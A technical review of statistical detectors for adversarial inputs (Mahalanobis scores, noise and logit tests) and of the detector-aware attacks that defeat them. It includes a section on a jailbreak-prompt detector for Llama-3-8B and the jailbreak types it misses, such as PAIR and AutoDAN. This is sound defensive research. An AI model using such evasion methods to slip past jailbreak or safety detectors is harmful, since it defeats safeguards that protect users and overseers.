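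Yun and colleagues found that attacks differ in how they affect a network's layers. FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack produced sharp peaks of reconstruction error at particular layers. PGD and Square Attack produced flatter profiles, closer to those of clean images, and the logit test detected them better than the recovery test did. The results suggest that attacks share no single signature, at least at the level of layers. Both tests still had high AUROC across the five attacks, which can't come from training on those attacks because the tests were fitted only on clean images.

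Wang and colleagues say that detectors designed for gradient-based attacks struggle with a newer kind of attack, in which a generative model (a network that produces images) makes the change. These attacks concentrate the change in the salient, finely detailed parts of a picture instead of spreading it evenly. Their own detector does not use the protected network. They estimate the distribution of FGSM noise, vary its mean and covariance at random, restrict the resulting noise to the salient parts of clean pictures, and train a classifier to recognise it. On eight gradient-based and adaptive attacks, the detector's AUROC was between 98.6% and 99.4%, although it was trained on no real examples of most of them.

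### A comparison on medical images

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska compared their noise test with the Mahalanobis score on three networks: ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16. They adapted the networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, to chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Averaged over the three image types and four attacks, the noise test caught about 97% of attacks on the ResNet, 96% on Inception and 92% on the transformer, with false alarms close to 3% on each. Detection was lowest on retinal photographs, averaging 92%.

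The researchers report that the Mahalanobis score was less accurate on every network and raised more false alarms, but they give no figures for it. To save computation, they computed it from three layers of the two older networks and only one layer of the transformer. Using only one layer is a handicap, because Lee and colleagues had found that several can work far better. The study is therefore weak evidence that noise tests are better than Mahalanobis scores, but it does show that the noise signal appears in medical images and in a transformer.

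The detection rates also depend on which images are counted. The main results include only attacks that changed the label, which FGSM did for 71% of images. For the ResNet on chest X-rays, the detection rate averaged 99.1% on these successful attacks, but 86.1% on all 624 test images, including those where the attack failed. The higher figure is arguably the relevant one, since missing a failed attack does little harm, but it overstates the share of all attacked images that the test would flag.

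Roth's and Yu's averaging attacks count against the claim that the test resists adaptation. That claim rests on the argument that it is hard to make a change that survives noise, but an attacker who doesn't know about the detector might accidentally make one by continuing the attack after the label changes. The study's attacks never continued past that point.

This is more likely because the test uses probabilities instead of logits. As in the earlier example of a confident error, noise can halve the wrong class's logit lead while barely changing its probability, so the shift can stay below the test's threshold.

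Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska concede that the test would handle altered patches less well, since light noise hardly affects them. They point out that a person could easily see a patch on a radiological image, though this holds only if someone looks at the image.

### Does combining the two signals help?

The two methods measure different things, so combining them might catch attacks that one alone would miss. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on batches of inputs in *USAD*. Like Grosse's two-sample test, their test checks whether a batch comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean images. It combines a statistic for feature displacement with one for noise sensitivity.

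The first statistic measures how widely the features of a batch are spread. Let k be a similarity between two feature vectors that equals 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The spread of a batch Z is

V(Z) = 1 − average of k(φ(z), φ(z′)) over all pairs in Z

The statistic is the squared difference between the spreads of the new batch and the reference set. If clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and the new batch 0.5, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.5 and the statistic is 0.01. Zhou and colleagues reason that attacks push features out of the region that clean images occupy, which changes the features' spread. The statistic measures this displacement only indirectly, because a whole batch could move without its spread changing. They acknowledge that their test doesn't target this case.

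For the second statistic, the defender makes several noisy copies of each image and computes the covariance matrix of their features. This matrix measures how far and in which directions noise moves the features. The statistic compares these matrices for the new batch with those for the reference set.

To combine the two results, Zhou and colleagues put them in a vector T and compute

TᵀΣ⁻¹T

where Σ is the covariance of the two statistics on clean batches. This is the formula for a squared Mahalanobis distance, applied to two test results instead of hundreds of features. To set the threshold, they mix the new batch with the reference images, split the mixture at random many times, and take the value that only 5% of the random splits exceed.

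The table shows the percentage of 50-image CIFAR-10 batches that each test flagged under PGD with a limit of 4/255. The rows differ in the share of clean images in the batch, and the last row gives the false alarm rate.

| Clean images in the batch | Spread alone | Noise response alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |
| 40% | 100 | 35.6 | 100 |
| 60% | 99.8 | 14.2 | 90.0 |
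| 80% | 77.8 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| 100% | 6.0 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

Against this unaware attacker, the spread alone was at least as good as the combination at every mixture, and much better when only ten images in the batch were adversarial. One reason is that adding a statistic with hardly any signal raises the threshold without raising the score. But this effect should be smaller than the drop Zhou and colleagues saw, from 77.8% to 35.0%. With two independent, normally distributed statistics, adding an uninformative one lowers a detection rate of 80% to about 71%. The way they weighted the two statistics may therefore also have contributed.

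The combination does better than the single tests across a range of attacks. With batches of 50 images, all adversarial, it detected all five attacks tested almost every time once the perturbation limit reached 4/255. Zhou and colleagues report the same for the single tests only from 6/255. The combination's clearest advantage is against an attacker who targets the detector.

Yun's results for single images are similar. Combining the recovery and logit tests gave an AUROC of at least 95.95% on every CIFAR-10 attack, while the recovery test alone fell to 85.38% on Square Attack. On Carlini-Wagner inputs from ImageNet, however, the combination scored 91.19%, below both the recovery test (92.18%) and the logit test (94.06%). Combining signals seems to prevent the lowest scores, but it can do somewhat worse than a single test on attacks that the test already detects well.

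Batch tests work best when an attacker sends many adversarial inputs close together. In the earlier example of a million inputs with 100 adversarial ones, most batches of 50 that contained any adversarial inputs would contain just one, too few to change the batch's spread noticeably. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the 20,000 batches would also produce about 1,000 false alarms. Harmless changes in the incoming data can also trigger the test, since it detects any change in the properties it measures.

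### Text and language models

Text is a harder test of generality because an attacker can't change a word by an invisible amount. Word-level attacks instead replace words with others of similar meaning until the classifier changes its answer. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea behind the Mahalanobis score to these attacks by fitting a Gaussian to the features of each class. The features came from BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that classified film reviews, restaurant reviews and news headlines.

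Estimating means and covariances directly from BERT's 768 last-layer features was unstable. In some directions the features varied so little that the estimated variance was about 10⁻¹². The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation by this variance, so a deviation of only 0.00001 in such a direction adds 100 to the squared distance. Rounding errors and accidents of the training sample can then change the distance as much as an attack does. Occasional outliers in the training data also distorted these estimates.

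Yoo and colleagues dealt with the two problems separately. They first reduced the features to the directions that explain the most variation, using kernel principal component analysis, which can also capture curved patterns. They then used the minimum covariance determinant, which fits the Gaussian to only the most tightly clustered subset of the examples. Their detector had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. They compared it with detectors including Lee's score, without the logistic regression that needs examples of attacks, and a measure of how improbable the text was under GPT-2, an early language model. On film reviews classified by BERT, the GPT-2 measure had an AUROC of only 67% to 77%.

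In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend the same approach. They criticise Lee's tied covariance and give each class its own covariance matrix, built from a part that all classes share and a part specific to the class. Their estimator can also discard individual unreliable feature values instead of whole examples. They apply the resulting score to adversarial inputs, text written by language models, false statements by language models and hidden watermarks in text. This breadth fits the sceptics' view, because a score meant for all four tasks measures how unusual something is, whatever the cause.

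The most recent use is detecting jailbreak prompts, which people write or optimise to make a language model ignore its safety rules. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) fitted a Mahalanobis detector to the activations of Llama-3-8B, an open language model. This detector replaces an earlier defence that monitored two concepts at single layers, which attackers could evade.

Derya and Sunar reduce a prompt's activations, which have thousands of dimensions, to a fingerprint of 15 numbers between −1 and 1. They first compute the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts and is closely tied to whether the model refuses. They then measure how well a new prompt's activations align with this direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens (the word pieces that the model reads).

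They estimate one mean and one covariance matrix from 100 harmless prompts and another pair from 100 harmful ones. A 15-by-15 covariance matrix has 120 distinct entries, so 100 prompts give a noisy estimate. Derya and Sunar therefore use Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimate Σ̂ towards a simple matrix with equal variances and no correlations:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − δ)Σ̂ + δ·m·I

Here m is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the data. If the average variance is 0.01 and one direction has an estimated variance of 0.0001, a δ of 0.1 raises that variance to about 0.0011. A deviation in that direction then adds about a tenth as much to the squared distance as it did before.

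The detector targets prompts whose fingerprint resembles neither group. It scores each prompt by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer group and flags the prompt if the score exceeds the 95th percentile of the calibration scores. An openly harmful prompt can therefore pass, which is acceptable because the model would normally refuse it.

Derya and Sunar first tested the new detector on 164 prompts that they had optimised against the earlier defence but not against the detector itself. The AUROC was 99.46%. The detector caught all 164 prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate and 81.1% of them at a 1% rate. It needed no jailbreak examples for calibration, and detection stayed at 97% or higher with 20 prompts per group.

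The detector's results varied more across nine standard types of jailbreak, tested with 50 prompts each and no recalibration. It caught every prompt of five types and 96% of a sixth. It caught 88% of prompts with optimised strings of nonsense at the end, but only 72% of those from AutoDAN, which produces more fluent text. It caught 58% of prompts from PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until it works. Derya and Sunar explain that PAIR's natural-sounding prompts produce activations close to those of harmless ones. The earlier defence caught 77% of PAIR prompts, but it had been calibrated on examples of each type of attack.

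These results come from one model, and the choice of layers is specific to it. The perfect scores also need careful interpretation, because two of the five types were requests translated into Zulu and requests encoded in Base64, which represents data as strings of letters and digits. Both would score as unusual on a detector calibrated on ordinary English prompts. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of English instructions, so the experiment didn't test whether the detector would also flag a harmless question in Zulu.

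## What do feature statistics say where training data are scarce?

A harmless question in Zulu would probably score as unusual on a jailbreak detector calibrated with English prompts. Many other harmless inputs are rare too. If adversarial inputs lie far from the training features, they also fall where examples are few. The Mahalanobis score therefore matters most in regions of feature space where the fitting data contain few or no examples, but critics argue that it is least reliable there.

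### The coverage argument

Grosse and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm can only approximate the real distribution of each class, because the number of training examples is finite and often small. Class means and covariances are also approximations, and common types of input largely determine them.

Away from the common types of input, the detector relies on the assumption that features follow a Gaussian distribution. Kamoi and Kobayashi, in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, explain why trained networks are unlikely to produce one. A softmax layer compares classes mainly by the direction of the feature vector, so the features of each class tend to spread outwards from the origin like a spoke. In a network with two features, trained on handwritten digits, the fitted ellipses did not match the classes. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*,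 give the score's two main limits as its sensitivity to errors in the covariance and its assumption that the data are roughly elliptical.

Where training data are scarce, a rare clean input may lie far from the mean and set off a false alarm, while an abnormal input may go undetected because it lies in an empty region that the fitted ellipse covers.

A class with a single feature is enough to show both errors. Suppose 95% of the clean dog photographs have feature values around 0, and the other 5%, a rare breed, have values around 6. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 36 = 2.71, so the score, as a squared distance, is

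(x − 0.3)² / 2.71

A genuine photograph of the rare breed at 6 scores 12.0, while an input in the gap at 3 scores 2.7, yet clean data are 4.5 times denser at 6 than at 3. A cut-off of 6.63, which would flag 1% of inputs if the data were Gaussian, flags the photograph and passes the input in the gap.

With this cut-off, the detector flags about 93% of the rare breed and fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the other dogs, for an overall false-alarm rate of 4.6%. Raising the cut-off to about 15.8 would lower this rate to 1%, but the detector would still flag a fifth of the rare breed and almost no other dogs. A low overall false-alarm rate can therefore hide a high rate for one kind of clean input. The higher cut-off would also let through everything between −6.2 and 6.8, including the whole gap.

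The example is a hard case for the detector, which has no other feature that could reveal the input in the gap. The problem would also disappear if the rare breed were a separate class with its own mean. Lee's score uses one mean per class, so the argument applies to variety within a class.

### Too few examples for the covariance

Scarce data would distort the score even if the features were exactly Gaussian. With n examples and d features, inverting the estimated covariance matrix inflates the average squared distance of new clean inputs by a factor of about n / (n − d − 1). With 512 features, the average should be 512, but it is about 517 with 50,000 examples, 571 with 5,000 and 1,051 with 1,000. With 512 examples or fewer, the matrix has no inverse.

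The average squared Mahalanobis distance over the training images is 512, however many there are. With 5,000 training images, new clean images average 59 higher, which is nearly two standard deviations, so a threshold set on the training images would flag far too many of them. Setting the threshold on held-out images corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't remove the noise in the covariance estimate.

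In Lee's experiments with 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the Mahalanobis score still beat local intrinsic dimensionality, so it can tolerate some scarcity. But a smaller set drawn from all ten classes has fewer images of every kind and leaves no particular kind out. The experiments therefore test the covariance estimate more than the effect of gaps in the training data.

### Which directions carry the signal

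If the Gaussian fit is so poor, the score's success needs an explanation. Kamoi and Kobayashi looked for it by splitting the squared distance into separate directions:

Σ_i y_i² / λ_i

Here y_i is how far the input lies from the class mean along direction i, and λ_i is the variance of the training features in that direction. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the nine most variable of the 512 feature directions accounted for about 70% of the variance. A logistic regression that used only those nine classified images as accurately as one that used all 512, at 94.1%, while one that used the other 503 reached only 20.5%.

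The pattern was reversed for detecting house numbers. The full score had an AUROC of 93.92%, compared with 94.05% for the 503 least variable directions alone and 88.09% for the first nine alone. A single Gaussian fitted to all the training images, without class labels, also scored 93.92%. Like house numbers, FGSM inputs varied more than clean images in the low-variance directions.

This partly answers the coverage argument. The score can work even if the Gaussian shape is wrong in the directions that separate the classes, because the useful signal lies in other directions. But those directions have small variances, which are hard to estimate reliably, as Yoo and colleagues found with text.

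The signal isn't always in the directions where the training data vary little. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 with images from CIFAR-10, which are unfamiliar but resemble the training classes. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was only about 75%. The unfamiliar images lay further out than familiar ones in the 120 most variable directions but about equally far out in the rest, so the rest added only noise.

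As a rough calculation of how much this noise can matter, suppose unfamiliar images add 25 to the squared distance, all of it in 120 directions. Under the Gaussian model, the squared distance in those directions has a standard deviation of about 15.5, and the AUROC would be about 87%. Over 512 directions, the standard deviation is 32, and the same shift gives an AUROC of about 71%.

Ren and colleagues' remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels:

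RMD_k = MD_k − MD_0

MD_k is the squared distance to class k, and MD_0 is the squared distance to the background. A direction in which the classes don't differ adds nearly the same amount to both distances, so those amounts cancel. The table gives AUROC in percent. A pretrained network has learned from a large general collection, and fine-tuning adapts it to the familiar classes.

| Familiar data, unfamiliar data | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
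|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.91 | 81.01 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Pretrained vision transformer | 67.19 | 79.91 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | The same transformer, fine-tuned | 94.42 | 93.09 |
| Genetic sequences | Trained from scratch | 53.10 | 68.98 |
| Genetic sequences | Pretrained BERT | 48.46 | 60.36 |
| Genetic sequences | The same BERT, fine-tuned | 55.87 | 72.04 |

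The relative Mahalanobis distance helps a great deal on features from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task. After fine-tuning, the gain mostly disappears, except on genetic sequences. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish the classes.

A classifier of genetic sequences can also become worse at detection as its accuracy improves. When Ren and colleagues trained their network for longer, its test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%, but the AUROC of the ordinary score fell from 66.19% to 53.10%.

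The relative distance may make adversarial inputs harder to detect, because it cancels the directions that the classes share, and FGSM inputs stood out in directions of little use for classification. Ren and colleagues tested only unfamiliar inputs, so the size of this effect is unknown. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the relative distance still rests on preset statistical assumptions, which often don't carry over to other datasets, and that it works less well in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate.

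### When abnormal inputs move closer to the mean

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested the Mahalanobis score on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One network labelled recordings as normal or abnormal, and another distinguished healthy people from people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The researchers altered test recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a hospital, and measured how well the score separated them from the originals.

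The score did fairly well when the researchers changed the reference electrode, with an AUROC between 78.6% and 92.5%. But it did worse than guessing when they applied a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. The AUROC was between 26.3% and 34.8% for the mildest filter and fell to between 15.3% and 28.5% for the strongest, as stronger filtering made the recordings score as more normal.

A likely explanation is that removing the slow waves made the features vary less and drew them towards the class means. The Mahalanobis score treats an input at the mean as perfectly normal, but when there are many features, hardly any clean inputs lie there. With 512 Gaussian features, a squared distance of zero is 16 standard deviations below the average squared distance. The score therefore can't flag an input at the mean, even though training data are scarce there.

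The same problem affects flow models, which learn a flexible density by transforming simple random noise into data step by step. Bomatter and Gouk trained one on the recordings instead of on the classifier's features. When they applied a strong low-pass filter, which removes fast waves, the model's likelihoods gave an AUROC of 1.6%. This means the model almost always scored altered recordings as more normal than unaltered ones. Completely flat segments received the highest likelihoods.

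The typicality score treats unusually high likelihoods as suspicious, as well as unusually low ones. It raised the AUROC on that filter to 97.5%, but stayed close to chance on most of the high-pass filters. A two-sided Mahalanobis score could similarly flag inputs that are too close to the mean, so that an attacker would gain nothing by moving an input closer to the mean than normal inputs are.

Bomatter and Gouk's best detector checks whether the flow model maps a recording back to ordinary-looking noise. It gave some unaltered recordings very suspicious scores. The classifier was less accurate on the 1% with the most extreme scores, and Bomatter and Gouk suggest that these were rare kinds of recording that were scarce in the model's training data. Flagging such a recording is a false alarm when the aim is to detect attacks, but it is still useful to a doctor, because the classifier is more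 likely to be wrong about it.

In a smaller experiment, the detectors were fitted to one person's recordings and tested on eight other people. The best detector distinguished all eight from the first person. The classifier was considerably less accurate on six of them than on the first person, but more accurate on the other two. So unfamiliar data is an imperfect sign that a network will make mistakes.

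The variety of the data matters more than the amount. The detectors generally improved more when Bomatter and Gouk added recordings from new people than when they added the same number of segments from people already in the set.

### Agents in seldom-visited states

Coverage is harder still in reinforcement learning, where a software agent learns by trial and error. The agent's actions determine what it observes next, so a small fault can lead it into states it never visited in training.

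In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 clean episodes of a simulated moon lander, then introduced nine kinds of fault into other episodes. The Mahalanobis detector used the eight numbers that describe the lander, such as position, speed and tilt, instead of features inside the agent's network. Its average AUROC was 64.9%, sixth of the eight. The best detector, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, reached 87.4%.

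The Mahalanobis detector's scores vary widely around the average, depending on the fault. It scored 98.1% when the fault shifted all the readings at once, but it cannot detect delayed readings, because each one is a plausible state that arrived late.

Mittag and colleagues also found that, in benchmark episodes without any fault, the Mahalanobis detector tended to rate late states as more suspicious than early ones, with an AUROC between 64% and 68%. Comparing late faulty states with early clean ones would therefore count this drift as fault detection, so they compared each faulty state with the clean state at the same time step.

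*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a larger study by the same team, used ten independently trained agents in each of six environments. The Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 82.7% on four faults, against 95.8% for the best of 15 detectors. Kernel density, which doesn't assume a Gaussian shape, averaged 71.5%. The table compares the two in each environment.

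| Environment | Numbers describing a state | Mahalanobis | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) | 6 | 64.5 | 69.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 17 | 89.0 | 76.9 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 27 | 91.6 | 65.2 |
| Humanoid | 45 | 95.9 | 66.6 |
| Breakout (a video game) | 128 | 79.7 | 69.3 |

Kernel density did better in the two environments with the smallest states and worse in the other four. State size may explain this, although the environments also differ in other ways. A flexible density can follow an irregular shape if the data fill the space, but in higher dimensions they don't, and a rigid Gaussian may be the better estimate.

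The best detector in this study checks whether the last change of state was a plausible result of the agent's action. Adding a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the state and action are from the training data, didn't improve the detector's AUROC on these faults and delayed the alarm by about five steps.

Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, describe a more favourable case. A learned controller adjusts the magnets of a simulated particle accelerator, and a slower but more robust controller takes over if the Mahalanobis distance of the beam's profile exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained a network on 680,000 simulated profiles to compress each one into three numbers, and the training pushed these numbers towards a standard Gaussian. When they moved one magnet along the beamline, the Mahalanobis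 distance grew steadily.

Plentiful data, three dimensions and features trained to be Gaussian remove most of the difficulties described above. But the evidence consists of plots without detection rates. The profiles came from random changes around one well-tuned setting, so a good beam from a very different setting might trigger the switch too.

### Remedies for the Gaussian fit

Shrinkage, which Derya and Sunar used in their jailbreak detector, raises the smallest estimated variances. Adding a small constant to every variance, as both OOD-RL-Bench and the EEG study did, has a similar effect. Both keep tiny estimation errors from dominating the score, but neither changes the assumed shape of the distribution. Shrinkage does nothing in the dog example, which has only one feature, because the average variance it pulls towards is the variance itself.

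Robust covariance estimation, which Yoo and colleagues applied to text, has the opposite strengths because it fits only the most tightly clustered examples. In the dog example, an ideal robust fit would describe only the main group, with mean 0 and variance 1. The table compares this fit with the ordinary fit and with one that gives each group its own mean. All three use a cut-off of 6.63.

| Fit | Squared distance at 3 (the gap) | Squared distance at 6 (the rare breed) | Flagged |
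|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 2.7 | 12.0 | Rare breed only |
| Robust fit to the main group | 9.0 | 36.0 | Both |
| Separate mean for each group | 9.0 | 0.0 | Gap only |

The robust fit closes the gap, but it scores the rare breed as even more anomalous. Using a separate mean for each group solves both problems, but only if the defender knows the rare group exists and has enough examples of it.

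Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared ordinary and robust fits on agents that play Atari games. They reduced the network's features to 50 numbers, fitted a Gaussian for each action, and tested on equal numbers of normal and abnormal states. The abnormal states were noisy, adversarial or taken from other games. For an agent trained on Breakout, with abnormal states taken from Asterix, the robust fit classified 90.6% of states correctly and the ordinary fit 50.4%, about chance.

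For adversarial states made with FGSM, the ordinary fit was already 88% to 99.8% accurate, and the robust fit was sometimes slightly worse. In the racing game Enduro, the robust fit was 95.9% accurate at both attack strengths, and the ordinary fit was 99.4% accurate. The robust fit was also exactly 95.9% accurate on three of the four other kinds of abnormal state, which suggests that it caught nearly all of them and that its remaining errors were false alarms. If so, it flagged about 8% of normal states, although the threshold was set to flag 5%. The ordinary fit flagged about 1%. This matches the dog example, in which a wide Gaussian flags too little and a narrow one flags rare but normal states.

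Neither fit helped an agent trained on Asterix recognise states from Space Invaders. The robust fit was 46.4% accurate and the ordinary one 49.4%.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the length of the feature vector varies strongly in some networks. This violates the Gaussian assumption and helps explain why the score works well on some models and badly on others. They normalise the features by dividing each vector by its length before fitting and scoring, so vectors that differ only in length, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8), both become the same vector, (0.6, 0.8). *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the method has no settings to tune, which is an advantage where a defender has no abnormal examples.

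Normalisation consistently improved the detection of unfamiliar images across 44 models. It could also help with rare clean inputs whose feature vectors are unusually long or short. But it removes length as a sign that an input is abnormal. If an attack such as PGD produced its very confident errors by lengthening the feature vector, normalisation would erase that sign. The evidence comes from unfamiliar images, so whether normalisation helps against adversarial inputs is an open question.

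Flow models don't assume a Gaussian shape. A flow fitted to the dog example with enough data would learn two peaks and rate 6 as more normal than 3. When Ren and colleagues fitted flows to the features of their CIFAR-100 network, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images was 76.10%, barely above the 74.91% of the ordinary Mahalanobis score. Subtracting a background flow raised it to 78.34%, still below the 81.01% of the relative distance with plain Gaussians. The more flexible density didn't make up for having little data in the regions that mattered. A flow's density is also a guess where there are no examples, and the EEG results show that the guess can be badly wrong.

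### Do noise tests avoid the problem?

The logit-perturbation test measures how the network responds to noise added to an input, whether or not the training data include similar inputs. A rare clean photograph therefore passes if the network is as stable on it as on common photographs, even if its features lie far from the mean. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) describes a similarly local test for game-playing agents, which measures the curvature of the network's cost function at the state being tested.

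Roth and colleagues' noise test needs a standard for a normal response, and they compute it from the training data as a mean and standard deviation for each pair of classes.

In the earlier example of a dog and a cat, suppose that noise raises the log-odds of cat by an average of 0.5 for 95% of clean dog images and by an average of 3 for a rare breed that makes up the other 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 in each group. Pooling the groups gives a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.93. A clean image of the rare breed with the average gain of 3 then scores about 2.6, so the detector flags it because the threshold is 2.5.

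Real networks seem likely to respond to noise more strongly on rare clean inputs than on common ones, because they have had less training on the rare ones. Bomatter and Gouk's finding of lower accuracy on recordings that seemed rare also supports this. However, robustness to noise could carry over from common inputs, especially if the developer added noise during training, so the question needs to be tested.

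The thresholds also need data. On ImageNet, each image goes through 999 comparisons. If these were independent, an overall false-alarm rate of 1% would require each comparison to raise a false alarm only once in about 100,000 images, and one class has far too few images to estimate so low a rate. The comparisons are related, because similar classes tend to gain together, so the requirement is less strict. Roth and colleagues kept false alarms below 2% on ImageNet, but this average can hide higher rates for rare kinds of image, as an average can for the Mahalanobis score.

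The noise test can also miss abnormal inputs in empty regions, such as the one at (0, 1) in the earlier example with two features. The logits there are the same as at the class mean, so the input passes if noise moves its features as it does at the mean. The noise test doesn't assume a shape for the data, but it does assume that the network behaves differently around abnormal inputs.

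## Does detection survive an attacker who knows the detector?

An attacker who knows how the logit-perturbation test works can search for an adversarial input near which the network behaves normally. When researchers outside Roth's group tried this, the test detected almost none of these inputs. Fewer researchers have attacked the Mahalanobis score in this way, and their results are harder to interpret. A third test, which measures curvature, has kept part of its detection rate, but only against attacks by its own designers.

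### The noise test

In Roth and colleagues' evaluation, the logit-perturbation test still detected 71.4% of inputs from a detector-aware attacker on a wide ResNet. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the evaluation on CIFAR-10 using the code Roth's group had released. They kept the perturbation limit of 8/255 and the assumption that the attacker can read the network's weights and knows how the test works. Their attack fooled the network every time, and the test detected 0% of the inputs.

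Roth's attack was too weak because it only averaged the loss over noisy copies of the image. This made the wrong label stable under noise but still gave it an unusually large lead over the other labels, which can be enough for the test to flag the input.

Tramèr's group instead aimed for an ordinary lead, requiring only that the altered image's logits resemble those of a clean image from another class. The test caught 17% of these inputs, so inputs with ordinary confidence usually had ordinary stability under noise too. A version that used ten sources of noise and more computation caught only 10%, because each extra source can raise false alarms and the defender has to set stricter thresholds for flagging an input. Detection fell to 0% when the attackers also required the logits under noise to look ordinary.

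Hosseini and colleagues independently reached almost the same result with a 56-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 and the same limit on the size of the change. For their attack, called logit mimicry, they recorded each class's average logits for clean images with and without noise, then searched for altered images whose logits came close to both averages. They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that learns to detect adversarial images from the same logits the noise test uses.

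The table shows the percentage of adversarial inputs that each detector caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. The results are for the noise level, out of four, at which the detectors did best against mimicry.

| Attacker | Noise test | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know about the detector | 99.9 | 100 |
| Averages the attack over noise | 48.8 | 93.5 |
| Mimics clean logits | 2.2 | 1.6 |

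At the two higher noise levels, the noise test still caught 69.2% and 88.2% of the inputs from the averaging attack. A researcher who tried only that attack, as Roth's group did, could easily conclude that the test was fairly robust.

The test detected 2.2% of adversarial images at a 5% false-alarm rate, so it flagged clean images more than twice as often as adversarial ones. Some clean images have unusual logits. The attacker aimed for the class averages, so the altered images scored as more typical than many clean ones.

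### Retraining the detector on the evasions

A detector can also catch an input because it is too typical. After Hosseini and colleagues trained their learned detector on mimicry inputs, it caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. This is probably because few clean images have all 20 logits close to average at once, just as few clean images lie at a class mean in feature space.

The attacker then added the new detector's score to the objective, and detection fell to 1.7%. To prepare the detector for such attacks, Hosseini and colleagues ran 25 rounds of attacking it and training it on the resulting inputs. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry inputs, but only 2.9% of the inputs from a new attack on it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 0.6%.

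Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial inputs. This conclusion is broader than their experiments, which cover one network, one dataset and one small kind of detector. But the earlier argument about matching a clean image's features also applies to logits. A detector that uses only logits can't detect an altered image whose logits are ordinary both with and without noise, however long the defender trains it.

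### The test that counts steps to another label

Yu and colleagues had designed their detector to block this kind of evasion. It uses a noise check to reject images too close to a decision boundary and step counts to reject images too far from one. An earlier defence that relied on noise alone had failed against an attack that, according to Tramèr and colleagues, the step counts would have blocked.

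But both thresholds have to let most clean images through, so images within a certain range of distances from the decision boundary pass both checks. Tramèr's group found an adversarial version within that range for almost every image. Under Yu and colleagues' original limits on how much an image could be changed, the network's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

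Yu and colleagues' detector still caught 49.0% of inputs at a 20% false-alarm rate under their own detector-aware attack. Tramèr's group give two reasons why that attack was too weak. It combined four goals with little means of balancing them, so the goal of fooling the network probably dominated the others. Its version of PGD also used the raw gradient instead of only the gradient's signs. When a network is very confident, the raw gradient can be tiny, so the attack hardly changes the image.

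The detector counted its steps with the same version of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues think it would probably have worked better with the standard version, but they leave open whether the change would have made it more robust.

Tramèr's group defeated 13 defences, including Roth's and Yu's tests. The group contacted the designers before publishing, and every team acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which didn't reply.

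### The Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the class means and covariance, but they tested "garbage images" rather than adversarial inputs. These images lie close to a class mean in feature space but don't have to resemble any photograph. They report that input pre-processing was very useful for detecting these images. They also called knowledge of the means and covariance a strong assumption, because computing them requires information about the training data.

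*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), which proposes a detector based on how features move through a network's layers, includes a direct test on ordinary adversarial inputs. The test began with 1,700 adversarial inputs that had fooled a 110-layer ResNet but not the detector. A detector-aware attack then turned 25.7% of them into inputs that passed the Mahalanobis detector and still fooled the network, compared with 16.5% for the paper's own detector.

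About three quarters of the inputs therefore remained detectable by the Mahalanobis score, far more than the noise test caught in the outside evaluations. The researchers conclude that such attacks do not easily evade their detector. But Roth's group could have said the same about the noise test before others attacked it with a better objective, so the 25.7% evasion rate is best read as a minimum.

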